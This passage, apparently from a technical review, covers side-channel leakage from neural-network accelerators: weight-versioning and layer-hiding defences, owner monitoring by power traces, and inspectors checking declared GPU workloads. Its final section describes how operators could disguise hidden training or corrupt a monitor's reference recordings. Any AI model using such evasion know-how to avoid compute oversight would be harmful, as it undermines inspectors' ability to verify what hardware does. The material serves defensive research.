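t ≈ K / √(C‖ΔW‖² + C₀)

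Here t is the test score, K is the difference between the two averages, and ‖ΔW‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. C and C₀ depend on the chip and its noise, and both shrink as the tester collects more traces. The score therefore keeps rising with the number of traces, which it wouldn't do if the averages were equal.

Making the versions more different helps more than adding versions. The variation that V versions cause is proportional to (V − 1)/V, which rises only from 1/2 with two versions to 7/8 with eight. If the distance between versions stayed the same, that increase would lower the score by at most about a quarter. In the small digit network that Kurian and colleagues tested, the closest versions of the last layer also became closer to each other as the number of versions grew.

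They measured electromagnetic leakage from three networks on a Coral board. A score above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage.

| Network | Protection | Highest leakage score | Accuracy | Time per run | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, two fully connected layers | 2 versions of both layers | First layer: 155 to 152; second: 312 to 101 | 96.6% to 97.2% | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
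| Small photograph classifier | 2 versions of all six layers with weights | First layer: 207 to 186; other convolutions: 318–542 to 178–280; fully connected layers: 272 to 20 | 72.4% to 71.9% | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| EfficientNet | 3 versions of the first two layers | First layer: 511 to 146; second: 285 to 146 | 87.4% to 87.1% | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

Accuracy barely changed, but every network still leaked far more than the test allows. The leakage score for the digit classifier's second layer fell by a factor of about three. Since the score grows with the square root of the number of traces, a tester would need nearly ten times as many traces to see the leak as clearly as before. In EfficientNet, the third to fifth layers had only one version each, but they also leaked less because they received randomised numbers from the protected layers.

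The researchers came closest to the limit with eight versions of the digit classifier, trained to be very different. Most points in the second layer then scored below 4.5 and the peak was slightly above it, while the first layer peaked at 42. But this test used 20,000 traces. With the 100,000 used in the earlier test of the same network, a score of 42 would become about 94. The first layer also holds 78,400 of the network's 79,400 weights.

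Kurian and colleagues attribute the first layer's leakage to the input, which their defence doesn't protect. This is plausible, and such leakage would matter little to someone protecting weights from an attacker who already knows the input. But the study relied on leakage tests that can't show whether the weights leak too, or how many traces an attacker would need to recover a protected weight.

The defence is also slow. It increased EfficientNet's processing time from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds per picture, reducing its speed from 51 pictures a second to 16. Running two layers two extra times can't explain the added 42.5 milliseconds, because two extra runs of the entire original network would take only 39. Selecting and combining the versions must add much of the delay. Each training pass through the data took 2.7 times as long for EfficientNet, and 30 times as long for the digit classifier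 with eight versions.

None of this hides the layers, which Kurian and colleagues assume the attacker already knows. To line up traces for the leakage tests, they located each layer using methods from *TPUXtract* and templates of single layers. This also worked on protected networks. In the photograph classifier, each protected layer appears in the trace as two slots, one for each version. All versions of a layer have the same shape, so choosing between them at random doesn't change the layer's size or position.

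### Hiding the layers

*TPUXtract* suggests several ways to conceal layer structure but doesn't measure them, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe the overhead of hiding without quantifying it.

| Defence | Structure it could conceal | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal duration for every layer | Width and kernel size, as far as they affect duration | Time | Rough estimate for the digit reader |
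| Dummy operations | The number of layers and where each begins | Time and computation | Proposed by Kurian and colleagues |
| Random order | The order of layers on separate branches | Time and power | Proposed by Kurian and colleagues |
| Added noise | Small differences in width or kernel size | Power | Proposed by Kurian and colleagues |
| Shielding and filtering | Fine detail in all layers | Extra parts and space, but little delay | In use in military and industrial equipment, according to Mohammadi and colleagues |

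Making every layer take the same time requires slowing the others to match the slowest. On a processor that does one multiplication at a time, stretching the digit reader's fully connected layer to match its convolutional layer would increase the total time by 57%, from that of 62,192 multiplications to that of 97,344. Stretching the pooling layer as well would more than double the original total. The attacker could still count three layers, and could tell them apart unless the filler work resembled the real work.

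A chip can also make its power use uniform with balanced logic, in which every operation switches the same number of bits. Kurian and colleagues cite a 2024 design of this kind for systolic arrays, but it requires a custom chip. Balanced logic hides differences in the data being processed, but it would hide a layer's width only if idle multipliers switched as many bits as busy ones.

Meyers reports a way to even out power use by training alone. The researchers first trained a model to predict an FPGA accelerator's power trace from an image and the network's weights. They then retrained the network to classify digits accurately while keeping the predicted trace as constant as possible across images. This weakened an attack that reconstructs input images from power traces. The original network recognised 38.7% of the reconstructed digits without the defence and 22.1% with it, where guessing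 would give 10%. The defence reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point and required no extra time or hardware. However, it protects inputs, and networks trained this way could still have very different traces from one another.

Dummy operations are meant to disrupt how an attacker divides a trace into layers. TPUXtract finds the first layer by a jump in the chip's activity, so Kurian and colleagues suggest adding work before that point to make the search start in the wrong place. Dummy work between randomly chosen layers would also shift everything after it. But a dummy has to be large to pass for a layer. A fake convolution the size of the digit reader's real one would add 78% to the network's multiplications. Dummies that change from run to run also conceal less from an attacker with many traces, because the real layers appear in all of them.

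Running layers in random order does little to protect a network without branches. The digit reader has to finish its convolution before it can pool the results, so only one order is possible. Two independent branches with three layers each could run in 20 orders, but each order contains the same six layers. Shuffling the nodes within a layer helps protect the weights, because the attacker no longer knows which weight the chip is using, but it doesn't hide the layer's width. *Make Shuffling Great Again* found that a person could still count the nodes by eye. Kurian and colleagues add that this kind of shuffling assumes a chip that processes nodes one at a time, unlike an Edge TPU.

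*TPUXtract* suggests adding noise by running random operations on the accelerator alongside the network, or by combining the outputs of several networks. An ensemble of three equally large networks would take about three times as much computation as one. Hiding the difference between 963 and 965 nodes would take much less noise than hiding the difference between convolution and pooling. An attacker can also reduce the noise by averaging traces.

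Metal shielding blocks electromagnetic emissions, and filters smooth out rapid changes in the power supply, but neither changes how long a layer takes to run. Someone who owns the device may be able to remove the shield, so shielding is most useful against an observer who can't touch it.

*TPUXtract* also proposes combining layers in the model file to disguise them, which would require changes to the software libraries that run the network. *NeurObfuscator* similarly rewrites a network so that it computes the same function through a different sequence of operations. Ordinary layer merging by a compiler isn't enough, since Sun and colleagues recovered layers from networks that had already undergone it.

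### Treating the structure as public

Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key. A company could do the same with a network, by accepting that its structure may leak and protecting only the weights.

This suits a company that trains a public design such as MobileNet V2 on its own pictures, because its investment is in the weights rather than the structure. An attacker who identifies the design still has to recover the weights, which is much harder. The company can also put all the time and energy available for defences into protecting them.

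Masking only the weights suits a company less well if finding the layer structure was itself expensive. A competitor who learns the layers of an unusually efficient network can train new weights on other data, even if the original weights were masked. The company can replace a leaked key in moments, but to replace a leaked structure it would have to design and train another network.

The approach also fails if the product uses public weights, because an attacker who identifies the network can download them. The company would have to hide which public network it used, or retrain it so that the published weights no longer match.

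Keeping the layer structure secret makes private weights harder to recover, but a designer can't rely on that secrecy because TPUXtract recovered the structure of most networks without an error, and the effectiveness of the proposed defences against it is unmeasured. It is therefore safer to assume that an attacker knows the structure when testing the protection of weights, even if the company tries to keep it secret.

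### Monitoring by the owner

The owner of an accelerator can use the same leakage to check what the accelerator is doing. Meyers tested three such uses on FPGAs with on-chip voltage sensors, all with binary-weight networks.

The first identifies stolen networks by their power use. For each network, the researchers generated 128 test images, unlike anything in its training data, that should draw unusually high or low power. They ran these on a suspect network and counted how often its power use was high or low as predicted. In 200 comparisons across two boards and a range of temperatures, the right network's power use matched the prediction for 91% to 100% of the images, and the wrong networks' for 38% to 70%. Ordinary images from the training set didn't work.

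This fingerprint depends on the weights. The five networks of each type had the same structure and training data, so their layers couldn't have distinguished them. The tests compared separately trained networks, so they don't show how well the method would recognise a stolen network after a thief had retrained it slightly.

The second use is detecting inputs unlike those the network was trained on. The researchers set the detector to accept 95% of normal inputs and measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. With a digit classifier, it accepted 0% of random noise inputs, 13% of photographs, 31% of clothing pictures and 67% of altered digits. The best conventional method accepted 54% of the clothing pictures and 86% of the altered digits.

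The results were less consistent for a network that classified photographs. The power method missed 78% of traffic signs, compared with 48% for the best conventional method. The detection circuit is tiny, but it and its sensors draw 0.289 watts, adding about 31% to the accelerator's 0.929 watts.

The third use is detecting hardware faults. When 10% of the weights had flipped, the detector detected the damage within a quarter of a second at 30 images a second. With 1% flipped, it took 1 to 1.4 seconds on two digit-recognition networks. It couldn't detect that level of damage in a traffic-sign network within an acceptable time, though the damage reduced that network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

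### Checking declared workloads

An inspector might want to know whether a data centre is doing only the work it has declared. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power draw of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics processor, to tell whether it was training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models that weren't in its training data. It had to learn from examples of training runs, so it may miss training that an operator has disguised in an unfamiliar way.

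*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no such examples. The inspector records the processor's current while it does the declared work, which in this study was running a small language model and sitting idle, and then looks for current that differs from that record. This is similar to a template, but it tests only whether the current fits the declaration. Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, and the method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches for each. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

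It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the processor was active for only 28 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms while the processor was active, but 28 minutes is too short to rule out a rate of several an hour.

The method depends on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the processor's idle time, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. A dishonest operator could cause a less obvious failure by running some training during the recording. The monitor could then miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions, and later test the monitor with work they know to be undeclared.

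All the tests used one processor and one model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises didn't adapt to the detector. An operator who serves many models would have to declare and record each kind of work. An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. Computation unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, so after an alarm inspectors would still have to find out what the processor had been doing.
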